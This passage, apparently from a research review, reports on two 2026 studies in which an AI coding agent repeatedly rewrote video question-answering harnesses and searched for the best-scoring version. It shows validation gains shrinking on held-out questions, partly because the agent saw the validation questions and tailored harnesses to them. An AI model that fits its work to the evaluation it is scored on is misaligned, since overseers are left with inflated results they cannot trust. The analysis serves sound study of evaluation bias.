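*VHarness-SRSI* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of such a lead was real. The candidates were harnesses, programs that decide which video frames and tools a fixed vision-language model uses to answer a question. An AI coding agent repeatedly rewrote the harness, and the search selected the version with the highest accuracy on 450 validation questions.

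In two runs that allowed changes to three kinds of mechanism, the selected harnesses beat their starting point by an average of 13.9 percentage points on the validation questions. On 2,250 questions not used in the search, the gain was only 3.5 points.

Choosing once among many candidates cannot easily explain a gap of 10.4 points. The larger run tested 500 harnesses. If these had been equally good and made independent errors, selection would have inflated the winner's score by about 6.6 points. The early candidates changed the correctness of only about 5 percent of answers, and differences that small would inflate the score by just 2.3 points. But each round built on earlier winners, so lucky changes could accumulate, and the agent could see the validation questions and tailor the harness to them.

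Lin and colleagues tested the effect of seeing the questions by varying the agent's feedback on another benchmark, LongVideoBench. When the agent saw only which answers were correct and basic statistics such as frame counts, 54 percent of a difference in validation accuracy carried over to held-out questions. Showing it the question text and the model's responses lowered this to 35 percent, and adding video frames lowered it to 30 percent. Random noise accounted for about 15 percent of the variance in validation scores in every case, so the decline came from closer fitting to the validation questions.

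They also derive a formula for the share of the winner's lead that carries over:

true variance / (true variance + fitting variance + noise variance)

This is the earlier rule for proxy scores, with fitting as a second source of error. When the share of the lead that carries over was estimated from other runs, the rule predicted the winners' held-out accuracy with an average error of 0.34 points. Assuming that the whole lead carries over gave estimates 1.5 to 2.2 points too high.

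An inflated score can also distort the rest of the search, because new candidates must beat a score that was partly luck. Lin and colleagues estimated this disadvantage at about one point on Video-MME, the benchmark with the 13.9-point gain. Among the candidates that failed to beat the current winner on validation and also had held-out results, 37 percent beat it on the held-out questions.

Shorter searches can lose much less of their gain on held-out questions. *VideoHarness-RSI* (Xu and Chen, 2026) tested only ten new harnesses on 350 questions from LVBench, another video benchmark. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on these questions and by 8.2 on 882 held-out questions. On other benchmarks, the same harness gained 3.0 points on MLVU and 0.6 on Video-MME without further search. A held-out set from the same benchmark can therefore give an unbiased estimate of the gain on that benchmark but overstate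 the gain on others.
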